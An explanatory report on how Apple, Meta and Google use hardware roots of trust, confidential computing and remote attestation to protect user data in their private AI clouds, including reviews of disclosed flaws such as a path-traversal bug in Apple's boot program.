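# Hardware roots of trust in the private AI clouds of Apple, Meta and Google

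## What is a hardware root of trust, and why does a private AI cloud need one?

A private AI cloud is a service that runs AI models on a company's servers while promising that the company itself cannot read what users send. Apple, Meta and Google each operate one, and in all three the promise depends on a hardware root of trust. This is a chip component, with its built-in code and keys, that everyone has to assume is trustworthy. Trust in the rest of the server follows from that assumption. *Roots of trust*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute NIST, gives the shortest definition: "A starting point that is implicitly trusted."

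A private AI cloud needs a hardware root of trust because end-to-end encryption can't protect text that a server has to process. WhatsApp and iMessage encrypt messages end to end, which means that only the devices of the people talking hold the keys, and the company's servers can't decrypt the messages they carry. A large language model can't summarise encrypted text. It has to process the actual words, and since it is too big for a phone, the words have to be readable on a server. *Private Cloud Compute*, the post that introduced Apple's service, acknowledges that complete end-to-end encryption is not an option for this kind of work.

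Homomorphic encryption lets a server compute on data that stays encrypted, but it is slow. *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), from the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group that promotes protected hardware, rates both the technique's speed and the amount of data it can handle as low. Homomorphic encryption also can't show, by itself, that the server performed the right calculation.

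That leaves users of an ordinary AI service relying on the company's promises. Apple describes how even a well-meaning company might break them. A new software version may log more than anyone intended. A load balancer, the machine that spreads requests over many servers, may record thousands of user requests while an engineer troubleshoots. An administrator backing up a server during an outage may copy user data along with everything else. Outside researchers could not detect any of this. A hardware root of trust is supposed to let the user's phone check the server before sending it anything.

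### The three services

Apple announced Private Cloud Compute in mid-2024. It handles requests that are too complex for the models on a user's iPhone, iPad or Mac to process as part of Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features. The service ran only on Apple's own chips until June 2026, when Apple extended it to Google Cloud for the most demanding tasks, such as complex reasoning and agentic work, in which the model operates other software (*Expanding Private Cloud Compute*).

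Meta announced Private Processing for WhatsApp on 29 April 2025 and planned to launch it in the following weeks. Its first uses were summaries of unread messages and writing suggestions. Meta began rolling out Incognito Chat, a private conversation with its AI assistant, on 13 May 2026, according to Reuters' *Meta to launch 'Incognito Chat' for private AI conversations on WhatsApp* (2026). Incognito Chat was text-only at launch. Quartz (2026) reported that the earlier features had run on smaller models.

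Google launched Private AI Compute on 11 November 2025 to run its Gemini models on personal data. Yagnik's *Private AI Compute* (2025) lists two initial features: more timely suggestions from Magic Cue on the Pixel 10 phone, and summaries of Recorder transcripts in more languages.

### Why the trust starts in hardware

Software can't prove that it hasn't been tampered with, because any layer beneath it can interfere. An application depends on the operating system, which depends on firmware, which depends on the chip. The Confidential Computing Consortium therefore argues that protection belongs in the lowest layer available, the silicon. NIST's *Roots of Trust* adds that malware cannot tamper with functions that hardware performs.

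The chain has to end somewhere, though. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues), the internet engineering community's reference model for such checks, mostly reserves the term "root of trust" for components that produce no evidence about themselves. Someone else, usually the manufacturer, has to vouch for them. A root of trust therefore moves the need for trust to a small component and the company that made it.

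The trusted computing base (TCB) is everything that must behave correctly for the privacy promise to hold. On an ordinary cloud server the TCB is huge, because it includes the hardware, the firmware, the host operating system and the hypervisor, the software that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor that isolates code and data from the rest of the machine and from its administrator. This removes most of the host's software from the TCB.

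The most important form here is the confidential virtual machine (CVM), whose memory the processor encrypts and isolates from the host. The French cybersecurity agency ANSSI describes how this works in its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025). The processor reads data from memory and decrypts it with a key specific to that workload, the program works on it inside the TEE, and the processor encrypts the result before writing it back to memory. A hypervisor that reads the memory directly gets only ciphertext.

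Processors on the open market now include such features, among them AMD's SEV-SNP, Intel's TDX and NVIDIA's Confidential Computing mode for graphics chips. Meta builds on these commodity TEEs, while Apple achieves similar ends with its own servers and Google with its own AI chips.

### One request, step by step

Suppose someone receives a long message and asks the phone for a summary, and the phone's own model isn't up to it.

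When a server starts up, its chip first runs code that the manufacturer fixed in read-only memory. In secure boot, that code checks the digital signature on the next program, the bootloader, and runs it only if the signature is valid. The bootloader then does the same for the core of the operating system, and so on for each later layer of software.

Each stage can also measure the next before starting it. A measurement is a cryptographic hash of software or configuration, a short string that changes if the software or configuration does. An altered bootloader could record a false measurement of itself, so in the scheme that Birkholz and colleagues describe, the read-only code measures the bootloader and either signs the result or stores it where the bootloader can't change it. Secure boot keeps unapproved software from running, while measurement only leaves a record that someone can check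 remotely. With a confidential virtual machine, the untrusted host copies the starting image into memory and the processor hashes the copy.

The chip then signs an attestation, a statement of what the hardware is and which measurements it recorded. According to ANSSI, a typical report contains the measurements, the processor model, the firmware version and an identifier for the individual chip. The secret key that signs the report, called the attestation key, is held in the hardware and certified by the chip's maker. Anyone with the maker's public key can therefore trace the signature back to a genuine chip. The report can also include an encryption key that belongs to the server.

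The report then has to pass four checks. Its signature must trace back to the chip's maker. The firmware must be recent enough, since an attacker might otherwise restart the server with an old version that has known vulnerabilities. The report must also be fresh, or an attacker could replay one from before a break-in. MITRE's *Annex C Threat Model* (2026), a public draft on attestation in the cloud, prefers a challenge with a random number that the response must include. Finally, the measurements must match approved software.

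For that last comparison, the three companies use a transparency log, an append-only public record where nobody can remove an entry unnoticed. The log ties a measurement, which is otherwise just a number, to a particular release. Apple promises to publish the software behind each entry within 90 days, or sooner if the relevant updates reach users first. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) commits to listing hashes of its application programs before they serve traffic.

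The designs differ in who checks the server. Birkholz and colleagues call the server the attester, the party that examines its report the verifier, and the party that acts on the result the relying party. In Apple's and Meta's designs, the phone is both verifier and relying party. In Google's, the phone checks the front-end server it talks to, while an internal Google service checks the machines behind it and issues credentials only to those that pass. Like a passport office, the service examines the evidence once, and others accept the credentials it issues. This is practical when a request passes through many machines, but it also adds the service to the TCB. MITRE lists the risk that a compromised or coerced verification service approves evidence it should have rejected.

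The phone encrypts the message only after these checks, using a key tied to the attested server. Without that tie, an attacker could show the phone a valid report fetched from a good server, then read the traffic while passing it along. The attested server decrypts the message, the model writes its summary, and the reply returns encrypted. All three companies route the request through a third-party relay that hides the user's network address, and they design the server to discard the message afterwards.

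### What a valid attestation proves

If every step works, the phone has good evidence of which kind of chip is at the other end and which software that chip measured. This is much more than a privacy policy offers, but it covers only the chip type and the measured software.

Attestation doesn't show that the software is free of flaws. MITRE uses the example of a buffer overflow, a common programming error that lets an attacker overwrite memory. A program with this flaw still produces the same valid measurement every time. The measurement also may not cover everything that runs. ANSSI points out that a host can add memory to a confidential virtual machine after startup, and the original measurement won't reflect it. The usual remedy is for the measured code to launch other code only after checking it.

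MITRE concedes that the framework cannot detect forged measurements if someone has compromised the chip itself. A stolen attestation key is just as bad, because whoever holds it can sign a valid-looking report about software that never ran. ANSSI notes that such keys have leaked through hardware attacks.

A standard attestation also doesn't show where the machine is or who runs it. Rezabek, Passerat-Palmbach and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies*, consider this a serious gap, because a user who doesn't know whether the machine is in a guarded data centre or somebody's workshop can't judge the risk of physical attack. They propose that cloud providers publish their processors' identifiers so that users can check whether the one in the attestation report is among them.

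ANSSI raises a more basic objection to services of this type, warning that when a provider runs its own "confidential service" instead of renting out protected machines, users can never meaningfully attest it, because the provider controls all of it. The companies answer this objection with transparency logs. A log can't stop Apple, Meta or Google from approving a release that copies user data, but it forces them to leave a permanent public record of the approval. How useful that record is depends on whether outsiders can inspect the release in time, and on the phone software that performs the check, which comes from the same company.

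### Four attackers

How much protection all this gives depends on who is attacking.

An outsider on the network can intercept traffic and send hostile requests. Encryption keeps the outsider from reading the traffic, and the attested key makes it hard to impersonate the server, but hostile requests can still exploit weaknesses in the software. Meta's threat model includes malicious users who target other users and might use prompt injection, which is text written to manipulate an AI model.

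An administrator who controls the host software can start and stop virtual machines, read whatever lies outside the TEE, and manipulate the disks and network connections that the protected software depends on. In a private AI cloud, this administrator usually works for the company that promises not to look at users' data. Commodity TEEs exist mainly to stop attacks by such an administrator, but opinions differ on how well they do. The Confidential Computing Consortium aims only to make an attack not "economically or logically viable". ANSSI concludes that the technology is a useful extra layer but isn't secure enough against a hostile administrator who mounts targeted, active attacks.

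Someone with physical access can open the server, tap the wires between processor and memory, or try to extract secrets from the chip. The sources disagree about whether TEEs should withstand such attacks. The Confidential Computing Consortium expects protection against basic physical attacks, including monitoring of the memory bus, and excludes only long or invasive ones such as scraping a chip open. ANSSI reports that hardware vendors exclude physical attacks from their security targets, and MITRE leaves them to the cloud provider's physical security. Relying on the provider is reasonable for a rented server but harder to justify for these services, because their design is often meant to shut the provider out. Apple assumes that a skilled attacker might extract data from a single server, and tries to ensure that nobody can steer a chosen person's requests to it.

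Finally, the chip's maker could keep copies of the keys or build in a weakness, and so could a supplier or a government with enough leverage over it. Attestation can't protect against this, because it relies on the maker's certificate. According to ANSSI, the usual argument for accepting this risk is that customers needn't trust the company hosting the server as long as it doesn't collude with the processor's maker. This argument applies to some extent to Meta, which buys its processors from other firms. It is weaker for Apple's own servers, because Apple designs the chip, writes the software and employs the administrators.

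## How do Apple's own chips vouch for a Private Cloud Compute server?

Apple calls each server in Private Cloud Compute (PCC) a node. The nodes in Apple's own data centres use Apple processors with the same security hardware as an iPhone, and run a reduced version of the iPhone and Mac operating systems. To keep its staff from looking inside the nodes, Apple left out remote shells, which administrators normally use to log in to a server and type commands. It also replaced the usual monitoring tools with ones that export only a small, restricted set of operational data.

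The signature that a phone checks is worth something only because of the steps that lead up to it.

### From power-on to a running node

The first code to run is the Boot ROM, which becomes part of the chip during fabrication and cannot be changed afterwards, even to fix a flaw. Apple calls it the hardware root of trust. The Boot ROM contains the public key of Apple's root certificate authority, according to the *Apple Platform Security* guide of January 2026. It uses this key to check Apple's signature on iBoot, the bootloader, which then checks and loads the kernel, the core of the operating system.

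Each of these pieces of software comes in a container format called Image4, which Apple has used since the iPhone 5S. The container describes the software and holds its signature, according to *An analysis of iBoot's Image4 parser* (2025). iBoot has to read a container before it can check whether the contents are genuine, so the code that reads it is part of the trusted computing base. A mistake in that code could undermine everything that loads later.

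Apple also ties its approval to the individual machine, a step it calls personalization. Each processor has a 64-bit identifier, which Apple doesn't treat as secret. Apple's signing service includes this identifier in a signed manifest that lists what may boot, so a manifest for one machine won't work on another. On Macs, Apple puts the measurements of iBoot, the list of permitted programs and the other boot objects into a single manifest, so one hash of the manifest identifies the whole set.

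The Secure Enclave, a separate security processor on the same chip, has its own Boot ROM and operating system, sepOS. At startup, the Boot ROM checks the signature on sepOS before running it. Because of this separation, an attacker who takes over the main processor doesn't automatically get the keys the Secure Enclave holds.

A PCC node's operating system is still incomplete once the kernel has loaded, whereas an iPhone's is more or less complete at that point. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026), a security firm's account of a flaw in this stage, describes how the node loads the rest. The first ordinary program to start is darwin-init, which runs as root, the account with the most privileges. It reads the node's configuration and downloads cryptexes, which are signed bundles of code and data that contain much of the node's operating system and services. It unpacks and personalizes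 each cryptex, installs them one at a time, and triggers a "userspace reboot", which restarts the programs above the kernel. The services that handle requests start only after this reboot.

### The list of permitted code

Secure boot checks the software that starts the machine, but a server runs many programs after that. Apple controls those with trust caches, which are lists of program hashes. The system won't execute a program unless its hash is on one of these lists.

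Apple ships one list, the static trust cache, with the operating system, which locks it against changes early in the kernel's startup. Apple says the system can load more lists later only if Apple has signed them. On Apple's other platforms, some of these signatures are valid on any machine. On PCC nodes, Apple must sign each list and approve it for that particular node, and the Secure Enclave loads it so that it can't be changed later. PCC nodes also can't generate new machine code while running, which web browsers do to speed up web pages and attackers can exploit to bring in their own code.

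Normally the kernel would enforce such rules, and an attacker who controlled the kernel could switch them off, usually by editing the page tables. These records determine which parts of memory a program can write to and which it can execute. On recent chips, Apple has taken this power away from the kernel and split it between two small programs. The Secure Page Table Monitor runs with more privilege than the kernel and protects the page tables, while the Trusted Execution Monitor controls which code may run. The Trusted Execution Monitor has less privilege than the Secure Page Table Monitor, so an attacker who compromises it doesn't automatically gain control of the page tables.

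The Trusted Execution Monitor also handles Restricted Execution Mode, according to *Tracing Back to the Source* (2025), a series of posts on the internals of Apple's kernel. Broadly, the mode limits what code the machine may run. A PCC node needs something like this because it has to fetch and install software while booting, but once it handles people's messages, it shouldn't accept any code that it didn't have when boot finished. Apple's attestation depends on this restriction, because a node that took on new code after signing its report would no longer match the report.

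### Keys that stay inside the Secure Enclave

The node needs a secret that no other machine has for a phone to distinguish it from an imitation. That secret is the unique identifier (UID), which is a cryptographic key rather than a serial number. During manufacturing, the Secure Enclave generates the UID at random and burns it into fuses on the chip. This happens entirely inside the Secure Enclave, so according to Apple, neither Apple nor its suppliers see the UID or keep a copy.

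The Secure Enclave never outputs the UID. Dedicated circuits derive other keys from it and do the encryption or signing themselves. Even sepOS can only have these circuits use a UID-derived key and can't read the key. The chip's debugging connections don't expose the UID either. A software flaw in sepOS might therefore let an attacker misuse such a key on that machine, but shouldn't let the attacker copy it to another one. This is how the chip is designed to work, and it doesn't establish whether someone with a laboratory could still extract the key.

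After inspecting a node's hardware, Apple issues a certificate for keys rooted in that node's UID. Each private key stays in the Secure Enclave, and the certificate links the matching public key to a node that has passed Apple's checks. Phones won't send data to a node whose certificate they can't validate. Apple uses a similar arrangement for the iPhones and Macs that companies manage for their staff. The Secure Enclave in each device generates a "Silicon Identity Key", and Apple collects the public half during manufacturing and issues a certificate for it.

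*The Unofficial Guide to Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (Mortensen, 2025) points out that another machine could impersonate a node if it had a copy of the node's identity key. An ordinary computer could also do so if Apple, by mistake or under pressure, issued a certificate for that computer's key. The chip can protect its own key, but only Apple's procedures ensure that the certificate belongs to the right chip.

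The Secure Enclave also protects the keys that decrypt users' requests, and it manages the encryption of the node's data volume, the part of its storage that programs can write to. It generates new random keys for this volume at every reboot and doesn't save the old ones. Anything left on the volume, such as a fragment of a request or a file that an intruder planted, therefore becomes unreadable when the node restarts. This strongly protects against data building up over months, and it also protects the data on a drive that someone removes and tries to read elsewhere. The encryption doesn't protect data while the node is running, because the keys are then in use.

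Between reboots, Apple relies on software to delete each request once the node has answered it. Apple expanded its PCC Security Guide in 2026, and ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' documents, recorded a "Multi-Turn Agent" among the topics. This component makes deletion a little more complicated because it holds conversations over a persistent connection and keeps some limited state from one request to the next. The random volume keys don't limit how long that state lasts within a session, so users depend on the agent's code to discard it.

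### What the phone checks before it encrypts

Before a phone sends a request to PCC, it receives attestations from a group of nodes that could handle the request, each with that node's public encryption key.

Personalization makes every node's boot manifest different, so a plain hash of the manifest would give thousands of values for the same software. A procedure called "canonicalization", described in an appendix to the Guide, turns each manifest into a description of the software release before the measurements are compared with the transparency log. All nodes with the same software then correspond to one public entry, which researchers can examine once.

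The phone encrypts the request with a fresh key. It then encrypts a copy of this key for each node whose measurements match a release in the log, and for no others. The machines that relay the request can choose among those nodes, but they can't read the request or redirect it to a server that failed the check.

On the phone, a background program called privatecloudcomputed performs the validation. Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) established this in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* by taking the software apart on a Mac mini and then confirming the result on a research iPhone. SecurityWeek's *Apple Opens Private Cloud Compute for Public Security Inspection* reported that Apple has published source code for this program and for the attestation library. But Dittmar and colleagues note that Apple publishes only part of the source code and that the builds aren't reproducible, so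 an outsider can't compile the source and get a program with the same hash as the one in the log. Researchers who want to know what a node runs have to study the compiled program, which is slow.

Apple makes outside inspection easier than usual. It publishes the software images, with iBoot and sepOS unencrypted, and offers a Virtual Research Environment that runs PCC software on an ordinary Mac and simulates the Secure Enclave. Users can also export a report from their devices that shows which nodes handled their requests.

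The phone no longer checks every machine itself, though. In the 2026 Guide, Apple describes "transitive trust", in which one PCC node validates another's attestation on behalf of the user's device. Apple's new agent features need this because an agent running on one node may use tools that run on several others. The phone verifies the node it talks to, and the measured software on that node must verify the rest. A mistake in that software could send data to a node that the phone would have rejected.

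### No host underneath

A commodity TEE has to separate the confidential virtual machine from the host and, as the cloud security vendor Edera points out, from other customers' software on the same hardware.

A Private Cloud Compute (PCC) node on Apple silicon shares its machine with no other customer and has no untrusted host underneath, so a PCC administrator has no position beneath the node from which to interfere with it. The attestation is meant to cover the software of the whole machine.

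The entire operating system of a PCC node has to be trustworthy, because the node has no separate compartment that would protect the user's request if an attacker gained full control of that system. A TEE protects data even if the underlying operating system is compromised, according to RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*. But a confidential virtual machine usually contains a complete operating system of its own, and a serious flaw in it would also expose the data, which narrows the difference between the two designs.

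Apple tries to limit the damage attackers can do. The 2026 Guide describes a dedicated worker that decodes video and images, which Apple keeps apart from the programs that use the pictures because attackers can hide an exploit in a malformed file. Apple also tries to keep attackers from steering a chosen person's requests to a compromised node. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024), an early review by a security consultancy, describes this as a really interesting idea that nobody had applied to machine learning before, and adds that it also reduces the harm from hardware that leaks data.

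Even without a host underneath, a node has to get its configuration and packages from outside, over a network that administrators control.

### CVE-2026-20685, a flaw in the boot program

In 2026 a researcher showed how to abuse that dependence through CVE-2026-20685, a flaw in darwin-init. Apple paid $150,000 for the report. Amir (2026), in *Apple Pays Sentry Founder $150,000 for Private Cloud Compute Vulnerability*, identifies the researcher as Drinor Selmanaj, the founder and chief technology officer of Sentry.

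The mistake was path traversal, which is old and common. An archive contains other files, and each file's name determines where a program puts it when unpacking the archive. Two dots in a name mean "go up one folder", so if the program doesn't check for them, a file with enough of them in its name can end up almost anywhere on the disk.

Sentry explains how an archive could reach unsafe code in darwin-init. The program used the first four bytes of each download to decide how to unpack it. It recognised two Apple formats and passed everything else to a general-purpose routine. This included tar archives, a standard Unix format, because their identifying mark is 257 bytes into the file. The routine added each file name in the archive to the output folder's path without checking it. Apple had also left off the underlying library's protective options, which would have refused unsafe names.

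Two other safeguards could have stopped the attack. A function meant to validate each cryptex's configuration was empty in Apple's published source code. Darwin-init could also check the downloaded package against a hash in the configuration, but the hash was optional, so an attacker who supplied the configuration could leave it out.

The attacker still had to let the node finish starting up, because a node hangs and never starts its services if a cryptex fails to install. Cyber Security News' *Apple Private Cloud Compute Flaw Enables Root File Writes* reports that Selmanaj therefore built an archive containing both a structurally valid cryptex and the files with malicious names. The installation succeeded, and the extra files were written to the data volume, in places where they survived the userspace reboot.

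These files were written with root privileges, but the attacker still couldn't run a new program, because its hash wouldn't have been in a trust cache. Selmanaj instead planted a configuration file for splunkloggingd, a program that Apple had already approved. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes it as the component that filters a node's logs to prevent accidental disclosure. The program starts if it finds a configuration file on the data volume, and the planted file configured it to send its logs to Selmanaj's server.

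During test requests, the logs recorded which app had made a request, the type of task, request identifiers, information about the grouping of devices, response times and the number of tokens. Tokens are the word fragments that a language model processes, so their number shows roughly how long a prompt was. None of the reported values was the text of a prompt or an answer. Still, information about people's requests was leaving a node through an unapproved channel, and comments in Apple's source code reportedly mark some of it as unsuitable for public logs.

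A phone checking the node would not have detected the problem. The attestation covered the approved software and the installed cryptexes, which were all genuine, but not the files on the data volume that configured the software. A node that sent its logs to an outsider therefore produced the same software measurements as a clean one, and those measurements matched the transparency log.

It is hard to say how serious this would have been in practice, because Selmanaj tested the attack only in Apple's research environment, not on a live PCC server. On a real node, an attacker would have needed a way to supply the malicious configuration. Apple's entry in the public vulnerability database, MITRE's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026), describes the attacker as someone "in a privileged network position". That rules out most outsiders but not an administrator in the data centre, who is one of the people PCC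 is supposed to exclude. The data volume's random keys would also have limited the attack, since a full restart should make the planted file unreadable and force the attacker to start again.

GCVE's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026) lists a severity of 6.5 out of 10, assigned by a source other than Apple. The score reflects a serious loss of confidentiality but no loss of integrity, which seems too lenient for a flaw that lets someone write files as root. Apple's payment suggests that it took the flaw seriously. When it opened the bounty programme in 2024, it offered $150,000 for accessing request data or other sensitive user information from a privileged network position, and $50,000 for an accidental disclosure caused by a configuration error.

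Apple fixed the flaw in PCC release 5E290.3 and published its entry on 18 May 2026, more than two months before Sentry's account appeared. The entry describes the fix as improved validation of file paths, which closes the route Selmanaj used to get the file onto the volume. The entry doesn't mention any change to what the attestation measures, so a different flaw that let someone write to the same place might also go unnoticed.

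Commodity TEEs also have this gap between what the hardware measured and what determines the machine's behaviour. ANSSI warns about one case of it, memory that a host adds after startup. A sensible fix would be for approved programs to ignore settings from writable storage, or to accept them only if they are signed or measured. Hashing the whole data volume would be impractical because its contents change constantly.

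Dittmar and colleagues may have found another effect of settings that outsiders can't see. A phone sends PCC a token to prove that it is entitled to use the service, and Apple's published source code includes a check of the token's signature. When the researchers replaced the signature with zeros, the node still answered. They conclude that the check exists but doesn't seem to be active. A researcher who read only the source code would have concluded that PCC nodes check these signatures. The consequences are minor for now, since a request also needs a second, valid token.

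## How does Meta build Private Processing on AMD and NVIDIA chips?

Private Processing runs on commercially available AMD server processors and NVIDIA graphics processors (GPUs), and Meta relies on these chips to attest its servers. Unlike an Apple PCC node, each machine has an untrusted host operating system and hypervisor, which Meta's staff administer. Users' messages are supposed to be readable only inside the confidential virtual machines (CVMs) that run on this host and inside the attached GPUs.

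A request passes through several CVMs. The phone connects to one called the orchestrator, which has no GPU. The orchestrator forwards the text to a predictor, a CVM on another machine that runs the language model on an NVIDIA H100. In the 2025 summary feature, a third CVM used another model to check whether the summary met Meta's standards.

### How SEV-SNP shuts out the host

AMD's technology for CVMs is SEV-SNP (Secure Encrypted Virtualization with Secure Nested Paging). Its hardware root of trust is the AMD Secure Processor, a small ARM core on the same chip as the main processor. It runs its own firmware and prepares the machine before the main cores start. The technical primer *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) explains that the hypervisor can send the Secure Processor requests through a kind of mailbox but can't read its internal state, whatever privileges the hypervisor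 has.

When the host launches a CVM, the Secure Processor generates a random encryption key for it, so even two CVMs started from the same image have different keys. The Secure Processor loads the key directly into the memory controller, the part of the chip that reads and writes main memory, without exposing it to the hypervisor. The controller encrypts data only as it leaves the chip, so the chip's caches hold it unencrypted. The encryption depends on the physical address, so ciphertext copied to another address decrypts to nonsense. When the CVM returns control to the hypervisor, the chip also encrypts the contents of the CVM's registers.

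Encryption alone doesn't stop a host from interfering with memory it can't read. A virtual machine's memory addresses go through two translations. The virtual machine's operating system translates a program's address into one it treats as physical, and the hypervisor's tables translate that into an actual location in the memory chips. A malicious hypervisor could change its tables so that two addresses lead to the same page, or restore an old copy of a page after the CVM has updated it.

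AMD's defence is the Reverse Map Table. For each page of physical memory, it records whether the page belongs to the hypervisor or to a particular CVM, and the address that CVM uses for it. The processor checks the table when software accesses memory and raises a fault if the owner or the address is wrong. The hypervisor can still prevent the CVM from running or cut off its resources, but it shouldn't be able to change the CVM's memory unnoticed.

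The table uses no cryptography and is stored in main memory. *Security and Privacy Assessment*, a review by the security consultancy NCC Group (Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues, 2025), points out that the table is protected from software but not from someone who connects directly to the memory chips. The table works only if no attacker can alter those chips, even though the reason to encrypt memory is that an attacker might read them. The reviewers reconcile these assumptions by considering a thief who reads what is left in memory after a shutdown. That scenario does not cover someone who tampers with the memory of a running server.

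### From the chip's fuses to AMD's certificate

The Secure Processor measures a CVM's starting image, and AMD calls this measurement the launch digest. In Meta's system, it covers the firmware, the Linux kernel, the kernel's command line and a small temporary file system for startup, according to the service's white paper, *Private Processing for WhatsApp Overview* (2025). The temporary file system contains a hash of the main file system and checks the main one against it before use. The main file system contains a program that checks the application software and the models. AMD's hardware therefore measures only the beginning of the chain, and Meta's software checks the rest. Each item loaded later needs a proof that its hash is in a transparency log run by Cloudflare, and the CVM includes those proofs in its attestation.

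The attestation key is called the Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK). During production, AMD puts a secret into write-once fuses on each chip. The Secure Processor derives the VCEK from that secret and the version numbers of the chip's updatable components, such as the Secure Processor's firmware and the main cores' microcode. The key therefore changes when the firmware does. Firmware can calculate the keys for older versions but not for newer ones, so an attacker who controls outdated firmware shouldn't be able to sign as an up-to-date chip.

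AMD runs an online service that takes a chip's identifier and version numbers and returns a certificate for the matching public key. AMD signs this certificate with an intermediate key, and signs the intermediate key's own certificate with its root key. The WhatsApp app has the root key built in, so it can follow the signatures from the attestation back to AMD. Since AMD can work out the public key for any chip and version, it presumably keeps each chip's secret, or something derived from it. Apple says it has no copy of the Secure Enclave's equivalent secret.

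The phone must also check that the attestation belongs to the server it is talking to. The SEV-SNP report has a field that the CVM can fill with data of its choice. For each new connection, a program in the CVM creates a new key pair and puts a hash of the public key into this field, along with a hash of its other evidence, which includes a random number from the phone. It then puts the report into a TLS certificate, the kind that websites use. Meta calls this RA-TLS, for remote attestation over TLS. The CVM signs the certificate itself, which any computer could do, so the phone relies on AMD's signature on the report inside.

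Before sending any messages, the phone checks the signatures, the key, the random number and the log proofs. It also requires a minimum firmware version and certain security settings. For example, debugging must be off, because otherwise the host could inspect the CVM.

### What the GPU encrypts and what it leaves readable

SEV-SNP protects data in the CPU and main memory, but the language model runs on the GPU. NVIDIA's Confidential Computing mode is meant to extend this protection to the GPU.

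The H100 has its own root of trust. Before the GPU's firmware runs, built-in hardware checks that NVIDIA signed it, and the GPU measures what it loads. Each GPU has a unique identity key and an attestation key for its reports, and a certificate links the identity key to NVIDIA. In confidential mode, the GPU locks its debugging port and performance counters, which a host could otherwise use to extract data or infer information about it.

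The GPU's driver runs inside the CVM and sets up an encrypted session with the GPU using the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), an industry standard that lets hardware components authenticate each other. The driver and GPU agree on session keys, then encrypt the data they exchange over the PCIe bus with AES-GCM, a cipher that also detects changes, so the host controls the bus but can access only ciphertext.

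The H100 decrypts the data on arrival and stores it unencrypted in its own high-bandwidth memory. Meta acknowledges that an attacker could in principle tap this memory, or read what remains in it after a power cut. Meta considers the risk small because the memory sits in the same package as the processor and runs at very high speed, and because the GPU locks access during events such as resets.

The H100 also doesn't encrypt NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs that share a large model. Bakos Lang and colleagues weren't worried about this in 2025, partly because each model then fitted on a single GPU. The summariser used the small, 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. They warned that a system with several GPUs could be vulnerable to someone with physical access, although the attacker would need special equipment and would struggle to interpret values from the middle of a calculation.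 By October 2026, Meta's white paper covered uses that need several GPUs. Meta again cites the link's speed and the lack of commercial tapping equipment as obstacles to an attack, and says it is evaluating newer hardware that can encrypt NVLink, such as NVIDIA's Blackwell generation.

### Who checks which chip

AMD's attestation of the CVM and NVIDIA's attestation of the GPU don't include measurements of each other's component, so Meta links them in software. While the predictor boots, its measured code requests the GPU's attestation, validates it and compares the measurements with reference values that Meta fetched from NVIDIA. Meta also hard-codes which firmware versions it accepts. If a check fails, the CVM shuts down. An AMD attestation from a working predictor is therefore indirect evidence that the GPU passed.

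The phone checks the orchestrator's attestation, the orchestrator checks the predictor's, and the predictor checks the GPU's, so the phone never examines the GPU's attestation itself. This is similar to the transitive trust Apple described in 2026, with one more link. The phone has some influence over the later checks because it sends the orchestrator the current time and the oldest AMD firmware it will accept. If the orchestrator's rules differ from the phone's, it applies the stricter ones. Users can also turn on reports in the app that record the attestations of every TEE that handled their data, so a researcher can later examine the machines behind the orchestrator.

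*Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) reports that when the security consultancy Trail of Bits examined the system in February 2025, the CVMs switched on the GPU's confidential mode but did not request an attestation to verify the GPU. A Meta engineer could have built a device that posed as an H100, logged everything it received, and passed the work to a real GPU in ordinary mode. Meta added the attestation check before launch. Its design documents had assigned the check to the orchestrator, but the predictor performs it in the finished system.

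Outsiders still find NVIDIA's part harder to judge than AMD's. Bakos Lang and colleagues found no detailed public documentation of how the GPU's attestation works. Meta's code used an NVIDIA software kit that relied on NVIDIA's own cloud service to verify the attestation.

### Meta's threat model

Meta first published its white paper in June 2025 and last updated it on 20 October 2026. The paper covers three kinds of attacker: insiders with access to Meta's infrastructure, suppliers with access to its components, and malicious users who target other users. Meta assumes that insiders and suppliers don't work together. The paper excludes collusion between Meta and its hardware vendors because that would defeat the attestation.

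Meta's threat model includes insiders with physical access. Meta lists attacks on the host's hardware, attempts to pass off an already compromised machine as legitimate, and compromised parts from a supplier. Hess and colleagues assumed a similarly demanding scenario, in which Meta engineers have persistent physical access to the servers.

AMD doesn't promise protection against people who physically attack the machine. Asad and colleagues explain that AMD designed SEV-SNP to protect against the company that operates the hypervisor, but that it relies on the company that houses the machine not to tap its memory bus or tamper with its power supply. Meta fills both roles in Private Processing. It therefore promises more protection against physical attacks than the processor offers, and has to provide the rest itself.

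Meta doesn't claim to have closed this gap completely. It describes its approach as defence in depth, and lists memory encryption, host monitoring, physical data-centre security and anonymous routing. The routing is meant to stop an insider who has broken into one server from choosing whose messages arrive there. The network company Fastly runs the relay, and an anonymous credential shows that the request comes from a genuine WhatsApp user without identifying them.

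Some features use the relay only while the phone is being matched with a CVM, then connect more directly, so Meta may see the user's network address. To prevent targeting in those cases, Meta relies on random selection from a pool of a minimum size and strict limits on retries. Even perfect routing doesn't protect users whose requests happen to reach a compromised server.

An insider might not have to touch Meta's servers, because AMD's attestation doesn't show who owns the chip. Hess and colleagues note that attestation keys from compromised AMD chips are freely available online, and that AMD still issued certificates for those chips, valid for seven years. At the time of their review, the phone would have accepted any of them. An insider could have exploited this by putting a fake server behind the gateway that Meta runs, but an outsider would have had trouble because the phone also encrypts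 its traffic for that gateway.

The reviewers recommended an allowlist, so that phones would accept only chips that Meta had certified as its own. Meta implemented part of this. It records each chip's identity when a server joins the system, watches for unexpected changes, and publishes a fingerprint of each chip's AMD certificate in Cloudflare's log. Researchers can search the log for chips known to be compromised. Hess and colleagues rated the problem only partially resolved, because Meta's enrolment process trusts whatever chip is in a server when it first joins.

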